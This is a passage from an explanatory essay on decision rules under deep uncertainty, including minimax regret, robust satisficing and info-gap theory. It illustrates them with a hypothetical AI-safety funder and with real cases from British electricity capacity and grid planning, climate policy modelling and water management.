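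Stoye's weaker axioms offer a more limited defence. Under the important one, which Lim and Park call the independence of never strictly optimal alternatives, a new option that is not itself chosen can change the choice only if it is strictly the best in some scenario. *Maximin Safety* points out that this rules out the decoy effect for minimax regret. In the decoy effect, people come to favour an option because someone has added a clearly worse version of it.

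But the axiom does not cover Emergency, which sets a new record in Short, or the decoys in Anderson and Zachary's proof. It is more useful as a guide to auditing. A new proposal can alter the regrets of the others only if it is claimed to have the best result in some scenario, so a funder worried about manipulation can focus on checking those claims. The original table has three of them, Sprint's 90 in Short and Build's 60 and 100 in the other scenarios. A new proposal whose record result is accurate would pass the audit and could still change the choice.

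Anderson and Zachary suggest changing the benchmark instead. Median regret compares a strategy's payoff with the median payoff in each scenario. One extreme payoff has little effect on a median, and their theorem about decoys doesn't hold for median regret. It does hold for mean regret, which uses the average payoff. They also could not extend their proof about expected cost to median regret, so that proof doesn't rule it out.

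Median regret doesn't save the funder from Emergency, however.

| Menu | Sprint | Build | Split | Reserve | Emergency | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 40 | 32.5 | 2.5 | 5 | – | Split |
| With Emergency | 35 | 35 | 5 | 0 | 45 | Reserve |
| With two copies of Emergency | 17.5 | 57.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 | 37.5 | Sprint |

The figures are the largest shortfalls from the median. Adding Emergency still changes the choice from Split to Reserve. Exaggeration no longer helps, because raising Emergency's 110 points to 1,000 doesn't change any median. But submitting the same proposal twice changes the choice to Sprint, whereas a duplicate has no effect on ordinary minimax regret. An applicant who wanted to cheat would now submit many proposals instead of one exaggerated one.

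Median regret also fails a milder test for projects, under which removing a project that the funder rejects should not change which others it funds. Anderson and Zachary give a case in which a funder using the rule funds nothing when X, Y and Z all apply, but funds both X and Y when Z doesn't apply. Manski's reason for using regret no longer applies to the median version, because a small shortfall from the median option doesn't show that a strategy is close to the best.

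### A grid operator looks for a replacement

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has used minimax regret to decide which electricity grid reinforcements should go ahead. Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025) wrote *CSNP*, a note named after the Centralised Strategic Network Plan, for a review of this practice. They warned that the rule is "open to gaming by interested parties" and found the same weakness in a version that weights each scenario's regret. Zachary also co-wrote the paper with Anderson, so the two warnings are not independent.

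In the review's main report, also called *CSNP*, Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) recommended robust Bayesian analysis instead. Analysts calculate every option's expected cost under many sets of probabilities, then look for an option that is cheapest, or nearly so, under most of them. In *Centralised Strategic Network Plan Decision Making Tool (CSNP)*, NESO (2025) planned to explore this method for its coming network plan.

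For any single set of probabilities, adding a decoy cannot change the order of two options, but it can change the share of cases in which each comes first. In one of Palmer and colleagues' worked examples, which compares 32 combinations of grid reinforcements, one combination is cheapest in 57 per cent of cases and another in about 42 per cent. A near-copy of the leader could take half of its share and put the runner-up ahead, much as a new candidate can split a party's vote. Palmer and colleagues also have analysts check how much the leading option loses in the cases where it isn't the cheapest, which would expose such a result. That check brings regret back into the analysis as a warning to the planner rather than as the rule for choosing.

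## How the list of scenarios changes the minimax regret choice

The minimax regret choice also depends on which scenarios the planner lists. If the funder decides that transformative AI cannot arrive soon and drops the Short scenario, Build becomes the choice, because it is the best strategy in both remaining scenarios. If the funder drops Long instead, the choice is Sprint, and dropping only Medium leaves the choice unchanged.

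Adding a scenario can change the choice too. Suppose the funder adds a Very Short scenario, in which AI arrives even sooner than in Short. Sprint earns 95 points there, Build 0, Split 37 and Reserve 45. The funder now picks Reserve.

| Scenarios on the list | Sprint | Build | Split | Reserve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Medium, Long | 90 | 80 | 50 | 55 | Split |
| Medium, Long | 90 | 0 | 45 | 55 | Build |
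| Short, Long | 90 | 80 | 50 | 55 | Split |
| Short, Medium | 30 | 80 | 50 | 45 | Sprint |
| Very Short, Short, Medium, Long | 90 | 95 | 58 | 55 | Reserve |

The numbers under the strategies are their largest regrets. Any of the four can be the minimax regret choice, depending on which scenarios are listed. The probability of an added scenario doesn't affect the result. If a funder using expected value gave Very Short a weight of 1 per cent and divided the rest equally among the other three scenarios, Build's score would fall from 56.7 to 56.1, and the ranking of the strategies would stay the same.

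The funder could be badly wrong about Medium without changing the choice. On the original list, Build's payoff in Medium could rise from 60 points to almost 135 and Split would still be the minimax regret choice.

### Why a few scenarios decide the result

This is easiest to see when the planner can adjust a plan by degrees. Suppose the funder divides its budget between Sprint and Build, and each delivers benefits in proportion to the money it receives. If x is the share that goes to Sprint, the funder's regret is 80(1 − x) in Short, 30x in Medium and 90x in Long. Spending more on Sprint lowers regret in Short and raises it in Medium and Long. The maximum regret is lowest when 80(1 − x) equals 90x, where Sprint gets about 47 per cent of the budget and the regret is about 42 points. Regret in Medium is only about 14 points at that split, so Medium does not affect how the funder divides the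 budget.

Anderson and Zachary prove a general version of this result. If a plan consists of n numbers that the planner can vary continuously, then at most n + 1 scenarios determine the minimax regret choice, however many are on the list. Deleting the others would not change the choice. The result also holds for minimax cost.

It requires three conditions. Any mixture of two available plans must also be available. In each scenario, a mixture must never have more regret than the worse of its two plans. The full list of scenarios, and any shorter list taken from it, must each have a single best plan.

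The proof starts from the best plan, where several scenarios usually tie for the largest regret. Any change to the plan must leave regret the same or higher in at least one of the tied scenarios, or the change would be an improvement. A plan described by one number can change only up or down, so two scenarios are enough to rule out an improvement in either direction. For a plan described by two numbers, three scenarios are enough to rule out an improvement in every direction. Carathéodory's theorem extends this to n + 1 scenarios for n numbers.

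The limit on how many scenarios can affect the choice rises with the complexity of the plan. A funder dividing its budget among 20 programmes has 19 shares to set freely, so up to 20 scenarios could affect its choice. The problem is worst when a planner tests a simple decision against a long list of scenarios.

The limit doesn't apply to all-or-nothing choices. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios, in which every scenario matters.

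| Scenarios considered | Projects that minimax regret selects |
|---|---|
| All five | None |
| All except A | X and Y |
| All except B | X, Y and Z |
| All except C | X and Z |
| All except D | Y |
| All except E | Z |

More of the listed scenarios affect the choice here, but the choice is no more stable. A planner who overlooked scenario B would fund all three projects instead of none.

### Electricity capacity in Great Britain

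Planners in Great Britain have relied on minimax regret for more than a decade to decide how much electricity generating capacity to secure. Each year the system operator, formerly National Grid and now NESO, recommends an amount for the government to buy at auction for a future winter. Anderson and Zachary studied the 2015 report, which covered the winter of 2019–20. The report had five core scenarios for how demand and the electricity system might develop, and 14 "sensitivities" that varied factors such as the severity of the winter and the output of renewable generators.

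For each of these 19 scenarios, the analysts calculated the cost of securing x megawatts:

cost = £17,000 × expected unmet demand in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × x

The first figure is the value placed on each megawatt-hour that consumers want but do not receive, and the second is the cost of one megawatt of new capacity for the winter. Expected unmet demand falls roughly exponentially as capacity rises. In any single scenario, another megawatt is worth buying if it prevents at least 49,000 ÷ 17,000 = 2.9 megawatt-hours of unmet demand, which it does by running at full power through about three hours of shortage. The government's reliability standard is also three hours of expected shortage a year.

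The minimax regret choice was 47.8 gigawatts. Anderson and Zachary obtained the same figure from just two of the 19 scenarios, the ones with the highest and lowest costs. Both were sensitivities, so the five core scenarios had no effect on the choice. Analysts could have revised any of the other 17 scenarios without changing the result, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

The same thing happens whenever scenarios differ only in average demand and the cost of a shortage depends only on the gap between capacity and demand. Anderson and Zachary show that a planner can then ignore any scenario whose demand lies between those of other scenarios. Dent and colleagues describe the recommended capacity as a weighted average of the best capacities for the most optimistic and most pessimistic scenarios. It is closer to the best capacity for the pessimistic scenario because the cost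 of buying too little rises exponentially, while the cost of buying too much rises only in proportion to the surplus.

An independent panel reviews the capacity report for the government every year. At first it had no objection to the rule, which the Panel of Technical Experts (2015) called the best way to reflect a conservative approach to risk when several options were equally probable. Anderson and Zachary presented their analysis to National Grid, which used it as the basis for a thorough study of the sensitivities in its 2017 report. The study supported that year's recommendation, though the Panel of Technical Experts (2017) also discussed probabilistic and hybrid alternatives. In 2021 the panel was concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

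NESO still uses minimax regret, but its analysts now represent more of the uncertainty with probability distributions and put fewer sensitivities into the regret calculation (Panel of Technical Experts, 2026). With this shorter list, the rule no longer gave the level of reliability that ministers had previously chosen. NESO therefore added a "risk premium" of 0.4 gigawatts to its target for the auction held one year ahead, which brought the 2026 target to 5.0 gigawatts. NESO had first added a premium in 2025, when the Panel of Technical Experts (2025) supported it but saw it as a sign of the rule's limitations.

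The premium is good evidence that the list matters in practice. When NESO shortened the list, it had to adjust the result to match the caution of earlier years. Dent and colleagues had already warned that planners might choose the extreme scenarios to get an answer that looked reasonable. The 2026 panel wants a more formal approach to risk and a clearer plan for making the method fully probabilistic, but reports slow progress. It also notes that three reviews of the capacity market have described the government's targets as cost-effective, so the rule's sensitivity to its scenarios has not obviously led to bad decisions.

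### Choosing scenarios instead of probabilities

Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax regret largely replaces the argument about probabilities with one about which extreme scenarios to include. Dent and colleagues call the rule's objectivity "illusory" for the same reason. The funder no longer has to estimate how likely Short is, but it still has to decide whether to include Short on the list, and that determines whether the rule selects Split or Build.

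Ofgem, the British energy regulator, raised this problem in 2015 over National Grid's plans for the electricity network. Slides published by Cambridge Judge Business School (2024) quote Ofgem's letter, which described one scenario, Gone Green, as increasingly "overly optimistic". Ofgem feared that using it with minimax regret would make the network's needs look greater than they were. The objection was about the scenario's probability, but minimax regret doesn't use probabilities, so National Grid could act on it only by removing or rewriting the scenario.

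Whoever writes the list can also influence the result by choosing the extreme scenarios. The 2026 panel points out that NESO would share the blame for a blackout but pays none of the cost of surplus capacity, so it has a reason to be too cautious. The panel found no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited its position. But under minimax regret, adding one scenario could be enough to raise the target.

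A defender can reply that people who disagree about how likely a future is may still agree that it is possible. All three of the funder's advisers, for example, could accept Short as a scenario. Reviewers can also focus on the few scenarios that decide the result, whereas an expected value depends on the probability of every scenario.

This defence works best when the extremes have natural limits. A project's share of a budget cannot exceed 100 per cent, but transformative AI has no obvious earliest date. Someone can always propose a scenario in which it arrives a little sooner, so the funder has to decide which dates are too implausible to include. This requires a judgement about probability in the scenarios where evidence is usually weakest.

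### Limiting the influence of extreme scenarios

One response is to keep the extreme scenarios but give them less weight, as Dominitz and Manski propose with their degrees of membership. Dent and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem in capacity planning, because the extremes still determine the answer until their weights are low enough that they drop out, and then the next most extreme scenarios determine it.

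This is right about which scenarios matter, but weights can still change the answer gradually. If the funder that divides its budget between Sprint and Build gives Short a weight of 0.5, Sprint's share falls from 47 to 31 per cent, though Short and Long still determine the result. But the funder has to justify the 0.5, and Dent and colleagues could not find a way to interpret such weights as probabilities.

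Anderson and Zachary suggest limits that have a meaning in terms of probability. Plain minimax regret is equivalent to planning against an opponent who sees the plan and then chooses the scenario probabilities to maximize the plan's expected regret, which means putting all the probability on the scenario where its regret is largest. Under their proposal, the planner names a few core scenarios, attaches more extreme versions to each, and requires each extreme version to be no more likely than its core scenario. The opponent then cannot give an extreme scenario a probability above one half.

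Suppose the funder treats Very Short as an extreme version of Short and assumes it is no more likely than Short. Split has a regret of 50 in Short and 58 in Very Short, so its expected regret across the two is at most 54, when they are equally likely. Reserve's largest regret is still 55, in Long. The funder therefore chooses Split again, unless they allow Very Short to be about 1.7 times as likely as Short.

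With these limits, the theorem applies to groups of scenarios. If each group consists of a core scenario and its extreme versions, and regret curves upwards as the plan moves away from the best one, at most n + 1 groups determine the result. Several scenarios within each group can affect the result. Anderson and Zachary consider this an attractive compromise and report that Ofgem's *Decision making for future energy systems* (2020) also recommends an approach based on core scenarios.

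The compromise reduces the influence of a single outlandish scenario, but the funder still has to choose the core scenarios and defend the ordering. Agreeing that Very Short is no more likely than Short may be easier than agreeing on a probability for either, but an adviser who expects AI next year would reject the ordering as well as the probabilities.

### Using a set of probabilities

The funder could instead use all three advisers' probabilities without deciding which adviser is right. For each strategy, it calculates the expected regret under each adviser's probabilities and takes the largest of the three figures. It then picks the strategy with the smallest such maximum.

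| Weights | Sprint | Build | Split | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First adviser | 24 | 48 | 40 | 41 |
| Second adviser | 27 | 24 | 22.5 | 28 |
| Third adviser | 63 | 8 | 33.5 | 42 |
| Largest expected regret | 63 | 48 | 40 | 42 |

The choice is Split again. This time, the funder has used what the advisers know about the odds, so a scenario that all of them consider very unlikely would have little effect on the choice.

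But the result now depends on the list of advisers. Without the first adviser the choice is Build, and without the third it is Sprint. Removing the second adviser does not change the choice, just as removing Medium did not change it before. A funder that consults someone with even more extreme views may get a different answer, and it needs a reason to include or exclude that person.

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* notes that people who update each set of probabilities separately do not always learn from new evidence as they should. If the first adviser's predictions keep failing, she can revise her forecast each time and keep as much influence as the other advisers. The paper therefore attaches a weight to each set of probabilities, and the funder could use such weights to reduce the adviser's influence as her record gets worse.

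Analysts can also examine many more sets of probabilities than a few advisers would supply. Palmer and colleagues did this when comparing electricity grid reinforcements under four scenarios. With the original data, one combination of reinforcements was cheapest under 99.4 per cent of the probabilities they tried. When they raised its cost in one scenario by £10 million, or 0.04 per cent, both minimax regret and the new method favoured another combination. The new method also showed how close the decision had become, since the new choice was cheapest under 57 per cent of the probabilities. That share rose to 84 per cent if planners were confident that one particular scenario had at least a 40 per cent chance.

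This shows planners which disagreement about probability is worth trying to resolve. The results still depend on the list of scenarios, because the probabilities cover only the futures on it. The percentages also depend on how the analysts sample those probabilities. Dent and colleagues nevertheless prefer this approach for the British grid, where they think planners understand the possible futures fairly well. For problems with deeper uncertainty, they suggest that upper and lower bounds on many of the probabilities may be enough.

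### A hundred climate models

A planner can also make the list long and systematic, so that no one picks the scenarios one by one. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) did this for climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 integrated assessment models, which combine the economy and the climate to compare the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from warming. The 100 models were all the possible combinations of five projections of population, economic growth and emissions, two climate models, two accounts of the cost of cutting emissions, and five estimates of economic damage, all taken from published research.

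For each of the 100 models, Rennels and colleagues calculated the path of emissions cuts that would be best if that model were correct. They then tested each of these candidate policies in every model and calculated the regret for all 10,000 pairs. Within each model they used ordinary probabilities for uncertain quantities, such as how strongly the climate responds to emissions. They applied minimax regret only to the choice between models, for which they had no agreed probabilities.

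The minimax regret policy reaches net zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and then removes more carbon dioxide than the economy emits. About 80 per cent of the candidate policies reach net zero later. Under the minimax regret policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all the policies and models, it averages 2.6°C and reaches as much as 5°C. Rennels and colleagues also found that the policy with the highest average welfare, when all 100 models have equal weight, reaches net zero nearly 30 years later than the minimax regret policy.

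Minimax regret favours fast cuts because cutting emissions too slowly can lead to much more regret than cutting them too fast. When a policy emits about 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the best policy for a given model, its average regret is about four times as high as when it emits 500 billion tonnes less, and its largest regret is about 15 times as high. The highest regrets come mainly from the fifth of the models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, especially when emissions are also high. These models all use the same one of the five damage estimates.

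A few extreme scenarios can therefore still dominate a long list, but a systematic list makes it easier to see which assumptions those scenarios share. Critics can then examine the evidence for lasting damage to growth instead of disputing 100 models one at a time. Rennels and colleagues similarly expect better estimates of damage and of future economic growth and emissions to affect the result most. They also tried a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to the distant future, and still found that minimax regret favoured rapid cuts.

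The 30-year gap between minimax regret and equal weights is harder to interpret because the two policies were chosen from different sets of options. Rennels and colleagues chose the minimax regret policy from 100 candidates, but calculated the equal-weights policy separately, with a free choice of path. They also identified the candidate with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero emissions in 2050. If the options had been the same, this candidate would also have been the equal-weights policy. The gap between the lowest-average-regret and equal-weights policies therefore comes from the different options and not from a preference for avoiding regret. The different options may also explain part of the gap between minimax regret and equal weights.

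The study leaves out climate tipping points and covers only a narrow range of views on the cost of cutting emissions. Its policies also follow a path fixed from the start, although governments could change course as they learned which models were wrong.

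## Choosing what is good enough in most futures

A planner using robust satisficing decides in advance what result would be good enough and looks for the strategy that achieves it in the widest range of futures, rather than measuring each strategy against the best one available. Many specialists in deep uncertainty recommend this approach, including the developers of RDM.

In the 1950s, the economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" for setting a minimum standard, looking at options one at a time and taking the first that meets it. In *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, the philosopher David Thorstad gives the example of a shopper who wants a ripe, unblemished, medium-sized apple for under three dollars a pound and stops looking when she finds one. Simon favored satisficing because people have limited time and brainpower. Someone without those limits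 would do better to look for the best apple.

Robust satisficing is a way to compare strategies already under consideration. Mogensen and Thorstad explain in *Tough enough?* (2022) that a strategy is satisfactory in a scenario if it meets a given standard there, and robustly satisfactory if it meets that standard across a wide enough range of scenarios.

### The funder sets a standard

The table shows in how many of the three scenarios each of the funder's strategies meets a given standard.

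| Standard (points) | Sprint | Build | Split | Reserve | Most passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Split and Reserve |
| 45 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Reserve |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Build and Split |
| 60 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Build |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Sprint and Build |

At a standard of 40, Split and Reserve both pass everywhere, so the funder needs another way to choose between them. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating robust satisficing as a necessary condition for a good choice, so the planner can use other grounds to choose among the strategies that pass. They want to avoid implying, as the philosopher Michael Slote's version of satisficing does, that a person may knowingly take the worse of two options because it is good enough. Here, expected value with equal weights and minimax regret both favour Split.

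A strategy passes in every scenario exactly when its worst payoff meets the threshold. If any strategy passes in every scenario, the maximin choice does too, which is why Reserve leads at a threshold of 45. At 60, no strategy passes in every scenario, and Build leads despite earning only 10 points in the Short scenario. *Robustness Metrics*, by McPhail, Maier and colleagues, associates a higher threshold with greater aversion to risk, but in this table raising the threshold moves the funder from its safest strategy to one of its riskiest. The rule counts Build's 10 points and Split's 40 in Short as equal failures.

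The funder's board therefore has to agree on a standard, which may be as hard as agreeing on a forecast. Thorstad makes a similar point about Simon's kind of satisficing. One person can easily settle on what would be acceptable, but a group with different priorities may not even agree on which goods the standard should cover.

### The case for good enough

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010), in *What Makes a Good Decision?*, argue for robust satisficing. Their main example is a student choosing between half a dozen colleges. The textbook method is to score each college on everything that matters, weight the scores by importance and add them up. But the scores are guesses, because nobody can predict whether the student will get on with a roommate or whether the best biology professor will leave. The weights are guesses too, because a 17-year-old's interests may change. Schwartz and colleagues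 advise choosing the college that would remain satisfactory even if many of these guesses were wrong.

In another example, a saver wants a million dollars at retirement and looks for the investment plan that would produce it under the widest range of conditions. That plan may differ greatly from the one with the highest estimated return.

Simon recommended satisficing to people who could not do all the calculations. Schwartz and colleagues recommend it even to people who can, because more brainpower does not supply missing information. They regard robust satisficing, not expected value, as the right standard when nobody can give meaningful probabilities.

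They also defend it in some cases where people do have probabilities. For example, the expected merits of several excellent colleges may differ too little to matter given the uncertainty, but some would hold up much better than others if things went wrong. Choosing a more robust college is easy to accept because robustness only settles a near tie. Giving up a large expected gain is harder to justify, and the case for it depends on how much the standard matters. A saver who needs a million dollars to pay for care has a good reason to protect that sum, but a saver who chose it only as a round number has little reason to give up a good chance of three million for a slightly better chance of reaching one million.

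### Four versions of the rule

Mogensen and Thorstad distinguish versions of robust satisficing by what the planner counts and how "good enough" is defined. A planner can count the scenarios where a strategy does well enough, or the sets of probabilities under which its expected value is acceptable. "Good enough" can mean reaching a fixed result or keeping regret below a limit. Lempert and colleagues usually use regret, and define a robust strategy as one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures.

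The funder can apply all four versions, using its three advisers' forecasts as the sets of probabilities.

| What the funder counts | Fixed standard | Limit on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | At least 45 points: Reserve | At most 50 points: Split |
| Advisers' forecasts | Expected value of at least 46: Split | Expected regret of at most 40: Split |

In each case, only the named strategy passes every test. The result depends on the standards chosen. If the funder required an expected value of 45 instead of 46, for example, Reserve would tie with Split.

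### Counting futures can hide probabilities

At a standard of 60, Build passes in two scenarios and Sprint in one. Suppose an analyst divides Short into three scenarios, according to which company develops transformative AI first, with the same payoffs in each. Sprint now passes in three scenarios and Build still passes in two, so the choice changes to Sprint even though the funder has learned nothing new about when AI will arrive. Minimax regret still picks Split, because repeated scenarios don't affect it.

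The choice changes because counting scenarios gives them equal weight. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, the strategy with the most passes also has the highest expected value when all the scenarios are equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the operational researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta acknowledged this equivalence in 1972 for their own measure of robustness. Three of the five scenarios on the list are versions of Short, so Short gets 60 per cent of the weight, and Medium and Long get 20 per cent each. These are the first adviser's probabilities, so the analyst has adopted her forecast without anyone on the board agreeing to it.

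This result is awkward for a method meant for people who have no probabilities they can defend. Counting forecasts instead of scenarios causes a subtler form of the problem. Mogensen and Thorstad first consider why anyone would count forecasts. If the funder accepted any strategy that was best under at least one adviser's forecast, it could choose Sprint, Build or Split. If it required a strategy to be best under all three forecasts, it could choose none. Both rules give a single forecast too much influence. Robustness is appealing because a robust strategy should do well under most of the forecasts, but to define "most", the planner needs a way to measure the size of each group of forecasts.

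If that measure is the probability that each forecast is correct, the planner has ordinary probabilities, because, as Savage pointed out, anyone who assigns probabilities to several forecasts can average them into one. The funder could then maximise expected value, and would choose Build if it trusts the three advisers equally.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, based on the view of some philosophers, including James Joyce, that the right response to incomplete evidence can itself be imprecise. On this view, the whole set of forecasts represents what a reasonable person should believe, and no single forecast in it need be the correct one. The funder can then measure the size of a group of forecasts without saying how likely the group is to contain the truth. Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure this will persuade people, because planners often describe the probabilities as unknown,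 which suggests that a correct set exists. The reply also fails for scenarios, since exactly one of them will happen. They find the objection harder to answer for scenarios, which are what most robust satisficing counts in practice.

Schwartz and colleagues argue that comparing robustness doesn't require probabilities. Suppose one college has three biologists in the student's field and another has only one. The student can see that the first college could lose more staff and still be satisfactory, without estimating anyone's chance of leaving.

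Their answer works when one strategy passes in every scenario where its rival passes, and in others too. At a standard of 45, Reserve passes wherever any other strategy passes, so dividing the scenarios differently cannot put another strategy ahead of it. At 60, Build passes in Medium and Long while Sprint passes in Short, so the funder must decide how much each scenario counts. The objection is therefore strongest when every strategy fails in some scenario, which is also when planners most need help choosing.

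### Why settle for less than the best

Mogensen and Thorstad also object that a planner can care about robustness without satisficing. In the 1960s Martin Starr proposed the domain criterion, under which the planner considers every possible set of probabilities and picks the strategy that is best under the largest share of them. Simon's argument for satisficing doesn't explain why a planner should prefer "good enough" to "best" here, because the planner already has the full list of strategies.

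They look to voting theory for an explanation, treating each set of probabilities as a voter. Under Starr's criterion, each voter supports only its favourite strategy, as in an ordinary election. Robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable.

Approval voting avoids splitting the vote between similar options. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone. The combined policy wins. If someone then proposes a second version with larger subsidies, supporters of the combined policy may divide equally between the two versions, and the tax alone wins with 40 per cent against 30 for each combined version. Under approval voting, most people who accept one combined policy would presumably accept the other, so neither version harms the other's chances. This matters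 for planning because analysts can divide almost any policy into many slightly different versions.

The protection depends on using a fixed standard, because adding Emergency then has no effect on whether the other strategies pass. If "good enough" instead means a regret of at most 50 points, the funder initially chooses Split, which passes in all three scenarios. Adding Emergency, the crash programme that earns 110 points in Short and nothing elsewhere, raises Split's regret in Short to 70, so it fails there and ties with Sprint and Build on two passes each.

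Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard instead of RDM's usual limit on regret. Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because decision makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad consider this less important than keeping irrelevant options from affecting the choice. They add that a fixed standard is better suited to catastrophes. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it, but every policy would then have zero regret.

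The comparison with voting doesn't solve the problem of hidden probabilities. Approval voting prevents extra candidates from changing the result, but dividing Short into three scenarios adds voters. A small change in one forecast can also have a large effect. At a standard of 46 points, Split passes under all three advisers' forecasts. If the first adviser raises her probability for Short from 60 to 61 per cent and divides the rest equally between Medium and Long, Split's expected value drops to 45.85, so it fails under her forecast and ties with Sprint and Build.

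Approval voting also may not be the best alternative to ordinary voting, and Mogensen and Thorstad see this as the strongest remaining obstacle to their defence. Each of the funder's three advisers has a different favourite, so ordinary voting produces a three-way tie. But two advisers prefer Split to Sprint, two prefer Split to Build, and all three prefer Split to Reserve. A funder that compared strategies in pairs by majority vote would choose Split without having to set a standard.

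### Info-gap theory and the first estimate

Info-gap theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, is a mathematical form of robust satisficing. The planner starts with a best guess about the uncertain quantities, then considers larger and larger errors in it. A strategy's robustness is the largest error at which its result is certain to meet the standard:

robustness of c = largest α for which [ min over s within α of the best guess of w(c, s) ] ≥ standard

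Suppose the funder's best guess is that Short, Medium and Long are equally likely, and it wants an expected value of at least 48 points. If the true chance of Short is p, and Medium and Long remain equally likely, Split's expected value is 55 − 15p and Build's is 80 − 70p. Split meets the standard until p reaches about 47 per cent and Build until about 46 per cent, so Split is slightly more robust. Sprint and Reserve fail even if the best guess is correct.

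A higher standard leaves less room for error. If the funder raises the standard to 50 points, Split only just meets it at the best guess, while Build meets it until p reaches about 43 per cent, so the choice changes to Build. Schwartz and colleagues see this trade-off between the quality of a result and its robustness as the theory's central idea.

The result also depends heavily on the starting point. If the funder returns to a standard of 48 points but starts from the first adviser's estimate of 60 per cent for Short, only Sprint is good enough. Sprint stays good enough until p falls below 40 per cent, which makes it the most robust choice. The main criticism of info-gap theory is that it searches outwards from an estimate like this, which may be badly wrong under deep uncertainty. McPhail and colleagues exclude it from their comparison of robustness measures for this reason. They also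 object that it assumes uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor.

In *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues compared searching near an estimate with searching everywhere, using a model of a water system based on Sussex North in England. For robust optimization, they counted the scenarios in which a plan kept the risk of a shortage acceptably low. For the info-gap method, they ranked the supply and demand scenarios by severity, then searched outwards from the middle of both rankings through neighbouring scenarios until failures blocked every route. The info-gap plans cost more at every target level of robustness. Roach and colleagues attribute this to the method's stricter test, which depends on the order of the scenarios as well as the number a plan passes.

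Another critic, Moshe Sniedovich, argues that info-gap theory is just a form of maximin, because it uses the worst result within each range of error. Schwartz and colleagues reply that maximin protects against the worst outcome, which a planner may be unable even to describe, whereas robust satisficing seeks an acceptable outcome across many possibilities. Sniedovich has a point about the mathematics, since the formula contains a worst case. But an info-gap planner sets the standard a result must meet and finds how much error a strategy can tolerate, while a planner using ordinary maximin sets the range of possibilities and finds the best guaranteed result.

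Researchers in operations research have studied whether these two approaches lead to the same decisions. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) reports that versions of them can share a family of solutions under suitable conditions. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the only satisficing solution is never the best worst-case choice, whatever the size of the error. Fixing a standard can therefore lead to a decision that a planner would never reach by fixing the range of error.

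### A shortcut for institutions

Thorstad suggests judging all these methods less strictly, because he sees them as heuristics for making decisions, which need not define what makes a decision correct. A person could believe that the right choice always has the highest expected value and still think that an institution would choose badly if it tried to calculate that value.

He gives several reasons why it might. Under deep uncertainty, a probability model good enough to match these methods could cost more than most institutions can afford, and reputable consultants often refuse to build one. A more detailed model may also predict less accurately if analysts fit its details to sparse data. Shortcuts deliberately leave things out. With info-gap theory, for example, an analyst finds how much error a strategy can tolerate but doesn't calculate how bad the result would be beyond that point.

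Thorstad also has an answer to critics who say the methods only repackage old rules such as maximin. Most decision theorists begin with a finished list of options and scenarios, while specialists in deep uncertainty also give advice on how to build the model, look for new options and decide when to stop. He thinks this approach suits institutions, which have the resources for the analysis and usually decide in groups.

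But a shortcut needs evidence that it works, and Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has yet seen the long-term results of decisions made with these recent methods. The failures of traditional forecasting don't show that robust satisficing does better than other alternatives. Thorstad argues that institutions developed the methods for problems like the ones they now face. That is some reason to expect the methods to be useful, but it is much weaker evidence than a record of good decisions.

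The rule's hidden probabilities are less of a problem if a funder treats the rule as a shortcut. The funder can then accept equal weights as a rough approximation, provided it checks whether another reasonable way of dividing the scenarios would change the choice. Such a change would not affect the choice of Reserve at a standard of 45, but it would overturn the choice of Build at 60.

### Different measures, different rankings

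McPhail and colleagues studied how often measures of robustness agree. They used 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply in 125 scenarios, 19 policies for operating Lake Como in Italy in 28 scenarios, and 11 flood plans for a hypothetical Dutch river in 3,000 scenarios. For each pair of measures, they calculated the percentage of pairs of plans that both measures ranked in the same order.

| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Dutch river: damage | Dutch river: deaths |
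|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin and minimax regret | 46 | 98 | 90 | 98 | 89 |
| Maximin and equal weights | 41 | 95 | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| Minimax regret and equal weights | 95 | 95 | 94 | 100 | 89 |
| Minimax regret and undesirable deviations | 63 | 97 | 6 | 87 | 89 |

Maximin and minimax regret rank nearly every pair of flood policies for Lake Como the same way, but fewer than half of the pairs of plans for Adelaide. Many of the Adelaide plans never meet demand in their worst scenario, so maximin ranks them equally while minimax regret still separates them. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from ties rather than opposite rankings.

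The 6 per cent for irrigation at Lake Como is close to a complete reversal. "Undesirable deviations" adds up how far a policy falls below its own median result in the worse half of scenarios, so a policy can score well by being consistently poor. Both measures use some form of regret, but the other measure compares a policy with its rivals rather than with its own median.

Two decision rules can agree on most of a ranking and still choose different strategies. In the funder's table, maximin and minimax regret agree on four of the six pairs of strategies, but they disagree about Split and Reserve, the two strategies that matter most.

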